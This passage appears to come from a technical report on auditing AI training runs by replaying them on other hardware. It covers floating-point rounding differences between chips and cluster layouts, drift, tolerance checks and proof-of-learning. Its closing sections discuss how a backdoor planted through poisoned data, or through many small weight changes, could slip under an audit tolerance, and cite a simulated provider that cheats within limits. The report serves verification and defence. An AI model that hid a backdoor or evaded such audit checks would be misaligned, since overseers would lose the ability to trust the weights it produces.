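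Pinning the algorithm works well for repeating a run on the same machines, but it does not help much when the number of GPUs changes. Suppose the member state has two GPUs instead of four. Each GPU adds its own two gradients before the ring starts, so every segment comes out as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*), or 0.004. The original ring on four GPUs gave 0 or 0.008, so no segment of the replay matches the original, even though both runs used the pinned algorithm.

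A ring can also change when the number of GPUs stays the same, because NCCL arranges its rings to suit the connections it detects. If the member state's wiring led NCCL to visit the GPUs in the order 0, 3, 1, 2, the segment that starts at GPU 0 would become ((*a* + *d*) + *b*) + *c*, which is 0.008 instead of 0. The number of channels can vary too. Engineers can set a minimum and a maximum, but NVIDIA warns that NCCL may use fewer channels than the minimum for small messages.

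Donaghy and colleagues added the partial gradients on a single device and compared the total with the result of NCCL's reduce-scatter. The two agreed to a relative error of about 10⁻¹¹ but not bit for bit. They conclude that a single device cannot replay an order that depends on the topology, because it has no topology. That seems a little too strong, since an auditor who knew the order of the ring, the number of channels and the segment boundaries could in principle carry out the same additions on one GPU. NCCL's debug log can record its topology search and its choice of algorithm, and the most detailed setting prints what NVIDIA calls replayable trace information for every call.

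On a much smaller scale, *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructed by hand the order in which NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, adds a list of numbers on one Apple laptop chip, and checked the reconstruction bit for bit. A different NumPy version or platform would require repeating both steps. For a training cluster, the reconstruction would have to cover every channel and bucket, and it would still miss additions done inside a network switch.

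### Moving the data first and adding it locally

The other approach uses the network only to move data. Copying numbers from one GPU to another involves no rounding, so the route can't affect the result. The GPUs then add the copies, always in order of rank. The example becomes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d* in every segment, however the cluster is wired. The answer is 0, which is less accurate than 0.008, but a replay can reproduce it.

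The simplest way to add gradients in rank order is to send every GPU a full copy of every other GPU's gradient. On 48 GPUs, each would receive 47 buffers, 24 times as much as in a ring, where it receives slightly less than two. Making each GPU responsible for one segment moves much less data. GPU 0 collects every GPU's first segment, adds the 48 copies in rank order and sends the finished segment to the others. Each GPU then sends and receives exactly as much as it would in a ring.

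Direct exchange sends more data between servers than a ring does. If the 48 GPUs sit in six servers of eight, a ring that visits each server once sends about one buffer's worth out of each server during the adding phase. With direct exchange, each GPU sends 40 of its 48 segments to other servers, or 6.7 buffers per server. The links between servers are normally the slowest in the cluster, so this could slow the operation. A GPU may also need extra memory to hold copies that arrive before their turn. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues used direct exchange only inside each server and a fixed recursive doubling between servers, which on six servers took 3.5 times as long as NCCL's own all-reduce.

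Adding in rank order also makes the run simple to replay on fewer machines, provided that the auditor recreates the original partial gradients. A single GPU can compute *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* one after another and keep a running total, without needing a record of channels or segments.

Scientific computing has dealt with this problem for longer. Many of its programs communicate through MPI, a standard interface for passing messages between processors. *KaMPIng* (2024), a C++ library built on MPI, includes a reduction that adds terms in the same order for any number of processors. It arranges the terms, not the processors, in a fixed binary tree, much as Zhang and colleagues do inside their kernels. *KaMPIng* reports that this is faster than gathering all the terms on one processor, adding them there and broadcasting the result.

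The tree for the four gradients is always (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). Two or four GPUs can follow it easily. If three GPUs share the work and the middle one holds *b* and *c*, it can't add them, because they belong to different branches, and it has to send at least one of them on its own. Each term is a single number in many scientific programs, but in training it is a complete set of gradients for the model, so an awkward division of the work could send several extra sets of gradients across the network in every step.

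## Why the same operation gives different bits on different chips

If the member state replayed one step of a small run on a single accelerator from another vendor, it would avoid every problem of layout and network but would almost certainly still get different bits. Code that multiplies two matrices leaves the details of the arithmetic to the vendor's kernels and the chip's circuits, which differ even between two generations of GPU from the same company.

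### How a kernel divides the work

Accelerators multiply matrices in matrix units, circuits that multiply two small blocks of numbers and add the products to running totals. NVIDIA calls them Tensor Cores and AMD calls them Matrix Cores. A kernel cuts the large matrices into tiles that fit the unit. The H100 has one BF16 instruction that adds 16 products to each total and another that adds 8, so a sum of 2,048 products takes 128 or 256 instructions, depending on which one the kernel uses. Each instruction can add a rounding error to the total.

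A kernel may also use split-K, which divides the 2,048 products among groups of threads, for example into four lots of 512, and adds the four subtotals at the end. This regroups the sum as tensor parallelism does, but inside one chip. According to Rhyner and colleagues, kernels set the split based on the size of the matrices and the micro-batch.

Some kernels don't fix how additions are grouped. In an atomic addition, a thread adds its number to a shared total while the hardware keeps other threads out, and the threads go in whatever order they arrive. The three-digit machine can get either of its two totals for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, depending on which thread arrives first. Atomic additions are common in the backward pass of attention, where many blocks of text contribute to the same gradient, and they can make results differ between runs on the same GPU. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity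 on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes preliminary tests of scientific models in which identical inputs gave predicted forces that varied more than is acceptable in conventional quantum-mechanical software.

The choice of kernel can vary too. An autotuner times several kernels on the machine and keeps the fastest, so a small change in timing can change which one it picks. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) measured the effect with AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules bound to them. Pazienza ran the same predictions twice on an NVIDIA L4 GPU, compiling the model afresh each time. Only 35 of 1,500 predicted structures matched to the three decimals in the output files. The differences disappeared when he switched autotuning off.

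### Single operations that round differently

A multiplication followed by an addition can give two answers. Some instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while a fused multiply-add rounds only once, at the end. For example, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201. If a machine that keeps three digits rounds this to 1.02 and then subtracts 1.02, it gets 0, whereas a fused instruction gets 0.0001. The two results usually differ only in the last digit. Donaghy and colleagues note that compilers use the fused version in some places and not others, and that this varies by chip.

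Chips also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero. Values smaller in magnitude than a format's smallest normal number are called subnormals. They have fewer significant digits and are slow to process, so some chips replace them with zero. Apple's GPUs do this, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep subnormals by default. The threshold is about 10⁻³⁸ in FP32 but about 0.00006 in FP16, a 16-bit format with a much narrower range than BF16. Gradients can easily fall below the FP16 threshold. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) multiplied the FP16 number 2⁻²⁴ by 1 on AMD's CDNA 2 GPUs and got zero. The generations before and after it, CDNA 1 and CDNA 3, keep such numbers.

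Division is slow, so software often multiplies by a reciprocal instead. To average a value over 48 GPUs, it can compute 1/48 once and multiply every total by that. On the three-digit machine, 1/48 rounds to 0.0208, and 24 × 0.0208 gives 0.499, although 24 ÷ 48 is exactly 0.5. On real binary hardware, the two methods again agree when the number of GPUs is a power of two.

Functions such as exp and tanh are harder to reproduce across chips because chips compute them by approximation. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that maths libraries are not required to round these functions or 1/√*x* correctly, so the libraries on two platforms give different results. Suppose one library approximates exp(*x*) by 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 and another adds the next term, *x*⁴/24. For *x* = 0.48, the first gets 1.6136 and the second 1.6158, which round to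 1.61 and 1.62. Real libraries use far more accurate formulas, but the same thing happens in the last digit of FP32. Attention applies exp to every relevance score, so the results can differ in many places within a single layer.

Random numbers differ completely between vendors, because each supplies its own generator. Donaghy and colleagues found that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three unrelated sequences from the same seed. If a run uses dropout, a replay on another vendor's chip would therefore zero out different values, starting at the first step.

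An auditor can remove all of these differences by imposing the same conventions on every chip. For example, RepOps, the library of reproducible operations behind OPEN-1B, never fuses a multiplication with an addition, and it sets subnormals to zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do.

### Rounding inside the matrix units

Using one convention on every chip produces identical bits only if the chips round each operation the same way. *Verde* (2025), an earlier paper on RepOps, states this assumption and notes that NVIDIA GPUs generally follow IEEE 754 in FP32, but that compliant FP16 arithmetic is less common. Matrix units break the assumption more thoroughly because one instruction adds many products at once, and *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) notes that IEEE 754 leaves the details of such reductions to the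 manufacturer.

Rhyner and colleagues give this as their reason for not relying on a fixed order of addition across vendors, citing as evidence *Bit-Accurate Modeling of GPU Matrix Multiply-Accumulate Units*, from Microsoft Research. In that paper, whose November 2025 version is titled *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out the undocumented arithmetic of ten GPU architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD. They sent each matrix unit chosen inputs and inferred its rules from the outputs. To find how many digits a unit keeps, for example, they had it add −1, 1 and a small number, then halved the small number until the answer was wrong. They wrote the inferred rules as a program, which matched the chip in every bit on more than a million sets of random inputs for each instruction, apart from the internal encoding of some invalid results.

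Most NVIDIA instructions align the products and the running total to the largest of them, drop every binary digit beyond a fixed position, add what remains exactly, and cut the result to FP32. The result doesn't depend on the order of the terms within one instruction, but it does depend on how many binary places the chip keeps. For BF16 and FP16 inputs, the A100 keeps 24 and the H100 keeps 25.

AMD's MI250X (CDNA 2) rounds each product to FP32 and adds the products in pairs, rounding to the nearest representable number after every addition. The newer MI300X (CDNA 3) lines up the products much as NVIDIA's chips do, but then adds the running total in a separate step, rounding towards minus infinity.

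The results below come from applying these rules to three short sums, with the terms in the same order on every chip. The first two FP32 numbers after 1 are about 1.00000012 and 1.00000024.

| Sum | Exact answer | A100 | H100 | MI250X | MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ | 1.00000012 | 1.00000012 | 1.00000012 | 1 | 1.00000012 |
| 1 + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ | 1.00000012 | 1 | 1.00000012 | 1 | 1 |
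| 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 | −0.000001 | 0 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.25 |

No two of the four chips agree on all three sums. The last sum is an example from Xie and colleagues with −0.000001 as the running total. The MI300X aligns this total with products of about four million. At that size, the lowest bit it keeps is worth 0.25, so it rounds −0.000001 down to −0.25. The NVIDIA chips drop the small number instead. The MI250X keeps it because it cancels the two products first.

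These sums are extreme cases, but one training step computes billions of sums, and a single differing result breaks a bitwise match. Fixing the order of the terms would not help with any of the three.

The differences are larger in 8-bit arithmetic. For FP8 inputs, the H100 keeps only 13 binary places, so a product smaller than about one eight-thousandth of the largest term can be lost. Xie and colleagues connect this to earlier reports of unstable language-model training, and they recommend using the chip's slower 16-bit instructions for FP8 multiplications. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips keep 25 places for FP8. If the laboratory trained in FP8 on H100s and the member state replayed the run on Blackwell, rounding would differ in nearly every layer, even though both used NVIDIA hardware.

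The MXFP4 specification defines the exact value that a block's sum should have, but it leaves the precision, rounding and order of addition to the chipmaker. Two compliant products can therefore return different bits.

Khattak and colleagues extended the work on AMD to three generations, with test inputs that others can rerun, and checked their models on 10 million sets of random inputs. The oldest generation, CDNA 1, adds each small group of 16-bit products without internal rounding, unlike both of its successors. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software control cannot make small matrix results reproducible across devices. This is true of what the units return when a sum needs more digits than they keep, but not of training as a whole, because software can avoid the units, as some FP32 kernels do, or give them only sums short enough to need no rounding. Rhyner and colleagues take the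 second approach in CertiSum.

In the comparison of the two vendors' ordinary kernels mentioned earlier, the losses on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200 differed from the first step, before any weight had changed. The comparison does not show whether the matrix units caused the difference, because the two chips also ran different attention kernels.

A matrix unit follows fixed rules, so the same inputs always give the same bits, and a program can imitate the unit on another machine. The rules are easy to get wrong, however. For CDNA 3, the paper by Xie and colleagues gives one of the truncation points as 31 binary places, but Khattak and colleagues measured 32, which matches the code Xie and colleagues released. Khattak and colleagues also found that addition on CDNA 1 was exact, where an earlier study had reported three extra bits. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), from the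 same research group, covers eleven NVIDIA units and reports that the accepted model of the oldest, in the V100, gave wrong answers for some inputs. A state relying on such a model would do well to test it against a real chip first.

### What the vendors' deterministic modes cover

AMD and NVIDIA both offer a deterministic mode for training. These modes address variation between runs on one machine, but they don't change the chip's arithmetic.

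According to AMD's guide to Primus, its training software, one setting turns on a deterministic mode. This mode disables atomic additions in the matrix library, autotuning, and the PyTorch compiler that merges several operations into one kernel. It also forbids kernels marked as non-deterministic and forces the ring all-reduce. Even then, results are generally reproducible only if the cluster size, layout and set of libraries stay the same. AMD recommends the mode for debugging and validation, not for production. Its example scripts for mixture-of-experts models turn the mode off because they depend on fast kernels that the mode disables.

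The mode also doesn't cover model-specific kernels. AMD's software for DeepSeek-V4 includes its own kernels for attention, normalisation and other operations, each with its own switch, on by default. AMD trained an eight-layer version twice on MI355X GPUs with made-up data and compared the losses. Two groups of kernels made the losses differ, both only in the backward pass. One group was the fast attention kernels, which use atomic additions.

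The set-up that did repeat exactly turns all of these kernels off and computes attention the plain way, which means storing a score for every pair of tokens. For a text of 32,768 tokens, that is about a billion scores for each attention head in each layer. The set-up therefore fits only short texts, and AMD calls it "a correctness harness, not a training recipe". (The limit is in AMD's version and not in the model, because DeepSeek's own training software is reportedly deterministic.)

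NVIDIA seems to have greatly reduced the overhead of bitwise determinism. In October 2026, its engineers published *Scale Bitwise-Deterministic Pretraining with NVIDIA Megatron Core*, a post about the company's library for training large models. In the comparison by Rhyner and colleagues, Megatron Core repeats a run bit for bit in FP8 and FP4, including the backward pass, with 2% overhead. They don't credit it with producing the same bits when the batch size, the data, tensor or context parallelism, or the hardware changes.

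Users still have to choose compatible components. The vLLM documentation describes vime, a tool that combines Megatron's deterministic mode with deterministic text generation in vLLM, a program for running trained models. The first step in the instructions is to uninstall FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel.

At 2%, a laboratory could reasonably leave the mode on for a whole run, and the member state should want it to. If thread timing affected the original result, a replay might not match it, even on the original machines. With the mode on, any mismatch between two runs on identical clusters would at least need an explanation. But NVIDIA's mode doesn't guarantee that a replay will match on fewer GPUs or on AMD hardware.

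### Google's TPUs against NVIDIA's GPUs

Some states may want to verify on chips from neither company. Pazienza's AlphaFold 3 study covers two generations of Google TPU (v5e and v6e), three NVIDIA GPUs and an Intel processor. It tests a trained model running on one device, so it gives no direct evidence about training, but it distinguishes the effect of changing chips from that of repeating a run. Pazienza gave every platform the same inputs, weights and random seeds. For each prediction, AlphaFold 3 generates five candidate structures and returns the one with the highest score.

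| Comparison | Predictions that returned a different candidate | Identical structures |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e, compiled twice | 0% | 1,500 of 1,500 |
| TPU v6e, compiled twice | 0% | 1,500 of 1,500 |
| NVIDIA L4, compiled twice | 7.3% | 35 of 1,500 |
| TPU v5e and TPU v6e | 18.0% | 0 of 1,500 |
| TPU v6e and NVIDIA L4 | 20.7% | 0 of 1,500 |

Each of the two TPU generations reproduced its own results exactly, but they produced different results from each other for every structure. Both used the same compiler version and precision settings, but the compiler generated different machine code for each. The structures usually differed very little. The best two candidates often have nearly equal scores, so small rounding differences often changed which one was chosen.

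The two vendors' chips also use different default precisions. When AlphaFold 3's code does not set the precision of an FP32 matrix multiplication, a TPU rounds the inputs to 8 significant bits, an NVIDIA GPU rounds them to 11, and a CPU keeps all 24. The same line of code therefore multiplies slightly different numbers on each chip.

XLA, the compiler that translates AlphaFold 3 for each chip, has a setting that requests deterministic operations. With this setting on, the L4 produced identical results across repeated runs but took 3% to 12% longer. The setting did not bring the L4's results closer to the TPU's, and the two chips still returned different candidates in 21.0% of predictions. It also changed the L4's results, which differed from those without the setting in 11.3% of predictions.

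Higher precision helped much more. The largest part of AlphaFold 3 normally runs in BF16. When Pazienza ran it in FP32 and also forced full-precision matrix multiplications, any two of the five accelerators chose different candidates in only 0.3% to 2.0% of predictions. Either change alone left the v6e and the L4 about as far apart as before. Combining them took roughly 50% longer and still did not make the results identical. The improvement fits the evidence from the matrix units that much of the disagreement comes from low-precision arithmetic.

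Pazienza did not test Huawei's Ascend chips, which some governments might have to rely on. An AlphaFold result for TPUs would be a poor guide to how Ascend chips behave.

Some companies, such as Groq, have designed accelerators to be deterministic, and researchers experimented with Groq's in 2024 as a way to get repeatable results from neural networks. Such a chip removes the effect of thread timing, but it would not reproduce a run from an H100 unless it also rounded as the H100 does.

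## How far a faithful replay drifts, and what a tolerance can catch

A member state that replays a segment with ordinary kernels on another vendor's chips will almost certainly get different bits. It could still accept the segment if the two results are close enough, but to set a tolerance it has to know how far apart rounding alone would push them. That distance depends less on the size of the first rounding error than on how the following training steps change it.

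### How a difference grows from step to step

Take one weight and the simplest optimizer, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate *η*. Suppose the weight in the replay is off by a small amount *d*. The gradient depends on the weight, so it is off too, by about *h* · *d*, where *h* is the curvature of the loss (the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes). After the step, the difference is

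*d*′ ≈ (1 − *ηh*) · *d* + *r*

where *r* is the new rounding difference that the step adds.

Suppose *η* is 0.1. If *h* is 1, each step shrinks the old difference by 10%, and the total difference settles at about 10*r*. If *h* is −1, which happens where the loss curve bends downwards, each step enlarges the old difference by 10%. After 100 steps it is about 13,800 times larger, so an initial difference of 10⁻⁷ grows to 0.0014. A real model has billions of weights that affect one another, and its loss bends upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so some differences shrink while others grow.

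AdamW can also enlarge a difference because its update divides *m* by √*v*, so a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Suppose the contributions to one weight's gradient nearly cancel, and rounding leaves a total of 0.0001 in the original run and −0.0001 in the replay. On the first step, with the OPEN-1B settings given earlier, the original moves the weight down by 0.45*η* and the replay moves it up by 0.45*η*, the same distance that a gradient of 0.5 would have moved it. The rounding error therefore produces a gap twice the size of an ordinary first step. Later steps dampen the effect because the averages include older gradients.

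Rounding the weights back to BF16 also enlarges a few differences. Neighbouring BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so two updated weights that differ in the seventh digit occasionally round to values that far apart.

### Experiments with tiny perturbations

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small differences grow without rounding differences. They made training deterministic, copied a network at a chosen step, changed the weights of one copy slightly, and trained both copies on the same batches in the same order. Most experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on a standard set of small photographs for about 25,000 steps.

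They compared the finished networks mainly by their loss barrier. If the two sets of weights are *w* and *w*′, and *L* is the loss on the training data, the barrier is the largest value, for *α* between 0 and 1, of

*L*(*αw* + (1 − *α*)*w*′) − *αL*(*w*) − (1 − *α*)*L*(*w*′)

The barrier is how much worse a blend of the two networks performs than you would expect from how each performs alone. A barrier near zero means the runs found essentially the same solution.

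Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same kinds of change had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the scale of the starting weights still had an effect. But all the networks had test accuracy between 88% and 90%, so an auditor who compared only test scores would have seen almost no difference.

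The distance between the two sets of weights did not grow exponentially, although the formula above predicts that it would under constant negative curvature. It also grew in nearly the same way for every size of perturbation. If that holds for large models, the distance between two finished runs carries almost no information about what first separated them. An auditor who replayed a whole run and found the weights far apart could not tell whether the cause was a rounding error in the opening steps or a deliberate edit.

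Larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable, while Adam, which AdamW is based on, made it less stable. No combination of settings Kwok and colleagues tried removed the sensitivity at the start of training. A large pretraining run typically combines large batches and a slow initial rise in the learning rate with AdamW, so its stability is hard to predict.

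*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern. Tiny perturbations before an inflection point in training led to large barriers, and the paper conjectures that this point separates a chaotic phase from a calmer one. Both studies perturb training once, whereas a replay on other chips adds a new difference at every step. Neither study pretrained a large language model, but the results suggest that a tolerance will be hardest to set for the opening steps.

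### Drift between vendors and between layouts

Rhyner and colleagues measured drift in a language model trained with ordinary, uncorrected arithmetic. For the comparison between vendors, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200, starting from the same weights and optimizer state. Both chips processed the same sequence of 4,096 tokens in each step, using their vendors' own MXFP4 matrix kernels and a BF16 attention kernel. The table gives the gaps between the two chips' losses alongside the gaps from the earlier experiment that changed the layout during a run.

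| Difference in loss | Educational web text | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| AMD against NVIDIA, median step | 0.75% | 1.19% |
| AMD against NVIDIA, largest | 13.34% | 20.10% |
| Changes of layout on AMD, largest | 4.2% | 3.0% |

If the loss is about 2, a 0.75% difference is 0.015, which is 150 times the gap that Zhou and colleagues treat as a possible sign of a serious bug. An honest replay on the other vendor's chip would therefore look badly broken to engineers who debug on one kind of machine.

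The largest differences matter more than the medians for choosing a limit. On both datasets, the largest gap between vendors was about 17 times the median, so a limit loose enough to pass every honest step would be far too loose for a typical step.

Drift in a real run could be larger or smaller than these figures. Rhyner and colleagues gave both chips the same definitions for everything outside matrix multiplication and attention, including shared lookup tables for the activation function and explicit rounding in the optimizer. Two separately written training systems would differ in those places too. But each step used a single sequence, while an OPEN-1B batch is more than 1,100 times as large. Differences in the loss of individual sequences would partly cancel in such a batch, and larger batches made training more stable in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues. The model had also already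 been through pretraining, so the figures don't cover the sensitive opening steps.

The layout figures come from a different set-up, with four sequences per step and kernels that Rhyner and colleagues wrote themselves, so the table does not show that changing vendor does more damage than changing layout.

Drift is much smaller in FP32 and within one vendor. Srivastava and colleagues compared ten pairs of models that differed only in the type of NVIDIA GPU with ten pairs that differed in the order of the training data. They measured the Euclidean distance between the weights of the two models in each pair.

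| What differed | Distance between weights | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Order of the training data | 133.2 | 5.3 |

Reordering the data moved the weights about 120 times as far as changing the GPU did. So under these conditions, an auditor could easily tell a run on the wrong batches from an honest run on another GPU.

### Checking a segment against a tolerance

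The member state replays a segment from the laboratory's checkpoint and computes the distance *D* between its own final weights and the laboratory's. It accepts the segment if *D* is at most a tolerance *τ*.

To choose *τ*, somebody has to repeat a segment honestly several times, record the distances, and add a safety margin. If the largest honest distance is 1.1 and the margin is a factor of three, *τ* is 3.3. A replay at a distance of 2.5 would pass, and the member state could not tell whether it was an honest run with unusually large drift or a run with a small deliberate change.

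The repeat runs used to set a tolerance have to vary whatever the real replay will vary. Two deterministic runs on the same machine give a distance of zero, and no other machine could meet a tolerance set from that. A state with only AMD chips therefore can't work out a tolerance for an NVIDIA run on its own hardware and would need to rent or borrow some NVIDIA GPUs. It should also run the repeats itself, or have a third party do so, because the laboratory would benefit from a loose tolerance.

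The margin has to be fairly generous because a run contains many segments. OPEN-1B has about 810 segments of 100 steps. If the tolerance rejected one honest segment in 1,000, an auditor who checked all of them would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Why shorter segments help

Every segment starts from the laboratory's own checkpoint, so the difference starts at zero. A shorter segment gives rounding errors less time to build up, so the tolerance can be lower, by an amount that depends on how the errors build up. The table gives the total difference after a segment as a multiple of the difference that one step adds.

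| Steps in the segment | Errors partly cancel at random | Errors all add up | Errors add up and grow by 10% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 138,000 |

Cutting the segment from 100 steps to 10 lowers the tolerance by a factor of more than 8,000 in the last column, where errors grow 10% a step, and by a factor of about three in the first column of errors. The results of Kwok and colleagues make growth that fast look unlikely over a whole run, though something like it could happen briefly near the start.

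Shorter segments need more checkpoints, and checking them against a tolerance takes far more storage than checking for a bitwise match. For a bitwise match, the laboratory only has to publish a hash of each checkpoint, which takes a few dozen bytes. A tolerance check needs the weights themselves, because nearly identical files have unrelated hashes. An OPEN-1B checkpoint takes up about 16 GB if it stores each weight in two bytes and the weight's two optimizer averages in four bytes each. Keeping one for every 100 steps needs about 13 TB, and keeping one for every step needs 1,300 TB. A model with a thousand times as many weights would need a thousand times as much storage.

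### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and others proposed in 2021, was an early scheme of this kind. As Srivastava and colleagues describe it, a trusted third party retrains from checkpoints saved during the run and compares the results with the original sequence. Storage was a problem even for small models, since checking every step of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, would take 2.78 GB per step. Some statistical error would also remain because the comparison allows for hardware differences.

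A trainer can satisfy tolerance-based proofs without having trained honestly, so passing a tolerance check is much stronger evidence against accidents than against deliberate deception by a laboratory.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different test, usually called proof-of-training-data. It assumes that a model briefly overfits the data it has just seen, doing slightly better on those examples than on comparable ones. If a checkpoint does unusually well on the batches the laboratory declared for the previous steps, it probably trained on them. Srivastava and colleagues report that the procedure resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but object that the overfitting may not always occur.

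The overfitting test also seems better at confirming that the declared data was used in training than at showing that no other data was. If an insider added a few undeclared documents to a batch of millions of tokens, the model would still do unusually well on the declared ones.

### A tolerance for every operation

A segment can be shorter than a step. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a model, such as a matrix multiplication, so that an error in one operation cannot grow in the next. It is meant for customers who pay a provider to run a model and want to know that the provider ran the right one.

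To set the tolerances, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU. For every operation, they compared two GPUs' outputs number by number and recorded the size of the differences at a series of percentiles. They set the limit at each percentile to three times the highest value across all pairs of GPUs and all inputs. A result passes only if its differences stay within the limit at every percentile, so someone who cheated by changing many numbers slightly could fail even if no single number was far off.

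If the customer's own run exceeds the tolerances, the two sides look for the operation responsible. The provider divides the model into parts, the customer picks the first part whose output is too far off, and they repeat this on that part until one operation is left. With two parts per round, the search took 11 to 13 rounds, and the customer did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once.

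Both sides now agree on the inputs to a single operation, and they can settle the dispute in one of two ways. One is a mathematical limit on the rounding error. For a sum of numbers *x*ᵢ that takes *k* additions, the error in the computed total is at most

*γ* · Σ|*x*ᵢ|, with *γ* = *ku* / (1 − *ku*)

where *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32. For a sum of 2,048 terms, *γ* is about 0.00012. Errors partly cancel in practice, so Yao and colleagues normally use a limit that holds with a probability of at least 99.93%, which for this sum is about eleven times tighter. The other way is for a committee to rerun the operation and vote on whether the provider's result falls within the measured tolerances. For a joint laboratory, other member states could serve as the committee.

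For language models, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical limits. Yao and colleagues simulated a provider who knew all the limits and adjusted intermediate results to make the model choose a particular wrong answer. Under the mathematical limits, the attack succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. Under the measured tolerances, it never succeeded in 1,250 attempts per model, even in tests that made the tolerances three times looser.

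On Qwen3-8B, the failed attempts still closed about 4% of the gap between the right answer and the wrong one with the measured tolerances, about 7% with doubled tolerances and about 10% with tripled ones. So the influence a cheat can have grows roughly in proportion to the tolerance.

The system raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, which is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. At the upper end, 810 segments would produce two or three false alarms.

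A member state could adapt the method to check training. If the laboratory trained in deterministic mode, it could rerun a disputed step on its original machines and hand over the intermediate results, and the two sides could then search for the operation where their results diverge. But Yao and colleagues tested only forward passes, in FP32 and on NVIDIA chips. Training adds the backward pass and the optimizer, and repeats everything tens of thousands of times. Yao and colleagues' mathematical limits also assume that chips round to the nearest number as IEEE 754 prescribes. An H100's matrix units do not, so an honest laboratory's FP8 result could exceed a limit calculated for FP32.

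### Does honest drift leave room for a backdoor?

A tolerance has to be at least as large as the drift of an honest replay, so a deliberate change with a smaller effect will pass. Donaghy and colleagues argue that proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data could miss a backdoor for a similar reason. They rely on a 2025 poisoning study by Souly and others, in which a few data points were enough to plant one.

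The poisoning result strengthens the floor argument but doesn't quite establish it, because the result concerns the number of poisoned documents, whereas a tolerance limits the distance between weights. A few documents could still move the weights far enough to notice. A poisoned document of 4,096 tokens would make up just under 0.1% of an OPEN-1B batch. With a gradient of ordinary size, it would change the total gradient by roughly that much, and probably more, because the gradients of ordinary documents partly cancel.

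For comparison, results from different GPUs typically differed by 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per operation in tests by Yao and colleagues. Per-operation differences and gradient changes are not the same quantity, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that a check of a single step, in FP32 and on one vendor's chips, could detect one poisoned document. It probably could not with MXFP4 on two vendors' chips, where even the losses typically differ by about 1%. Detection is harder over a longer segment, because one document is a smaller share of the data and an honest replay has had longer to drift.

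The floor therefore depends on the number format, the hardware and the length of the segment. A member state that expects to check a run against a tolerance would benefit from asking the laboratory to train in a precise format, although this costs more.

Short segments have their own weakness, because the allowance restarts at every checkpoint. If honest errors simply add up, as in the middle column of the table above, one segment of 100 steps has a tolerance of 100 units, and ten segments of 10 steps have a tolerance of 10 units each, which is also 100 in total. Shorter segments then make a single large change easier to catch but don't reduce what someone could hide by spreading it out. They reduce the total allowance only if the errors also grow from step to step. If the errors partly cancel, the total rises from 10 units to about 32.

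An auditor could add up the signed differences from all the segments. Random errors would mostly cancel, while a steady push in one direction would accumulate. But rounding errors in an honest replay aren't entirely random. For example, the MI300X rounds part of each sum towards minus infinity, so an honest replay can also be biased in one direction, and the auditor would have to measure that bias first.

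The other common reply to the floor argument is that auditors can also test how the model behaves. This works well for tampering with broad effects, such as skipped training or a large quantity of slanted text, and it can also find a backdoor if the testers guess its trigger. An audit by replay also gives the testers a second set of weights to compare with the laboratory's. Slight differences between the two models on all kinds of text are plausibly due to rounding, but a sharp difference on one topic or phrase, with close agreement almost everywhere else, warrants investigation.

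Testers should run both models on the same machine with the same settings, so that any remaining difference comes from the weights. Rhyner and colleagues had a single model answer 32 general-knowledge questions, always choosing the most probable next token. With uncorrected MXFP4 arithmetic, none of the 32 answers stayed the same word for word when they switched from one question at a time on one GPU to batches of four on four GPUs.

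Behavioural tests can also catch differences that a distance between weights can miss. Kwok and colleagues found that a larger distance went with a larger loss barrier in the small image networks, but that the two had little or no connection in language models fine-tuned on specific tasks. A small distance therefore does not guarantee that two language models behave alike.

None of this helps much against a backdoor with an unusual trigger, such as a long random string, that an insider plants through many small changes. Testers would be unlikely to try the trigger, and each change could stay within the tolerance. To rule that out, an auditor needs a replay that matches bit for bit, because any tolerance could leave room for such changes.

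## Reproducing the original chip's rounding on other hardware

A member state can get a bitwise match on different chips if its machines round every result the way the laboratory's chips did. The laboratory can record how each result was rounded as it trains, but this slows training and takes up storage. Otherwise, the member state must work out the chip's rounding rules and imitate them in software, which doesn't affect the original run but leaves the extra work to the member state.

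### Rounding logs

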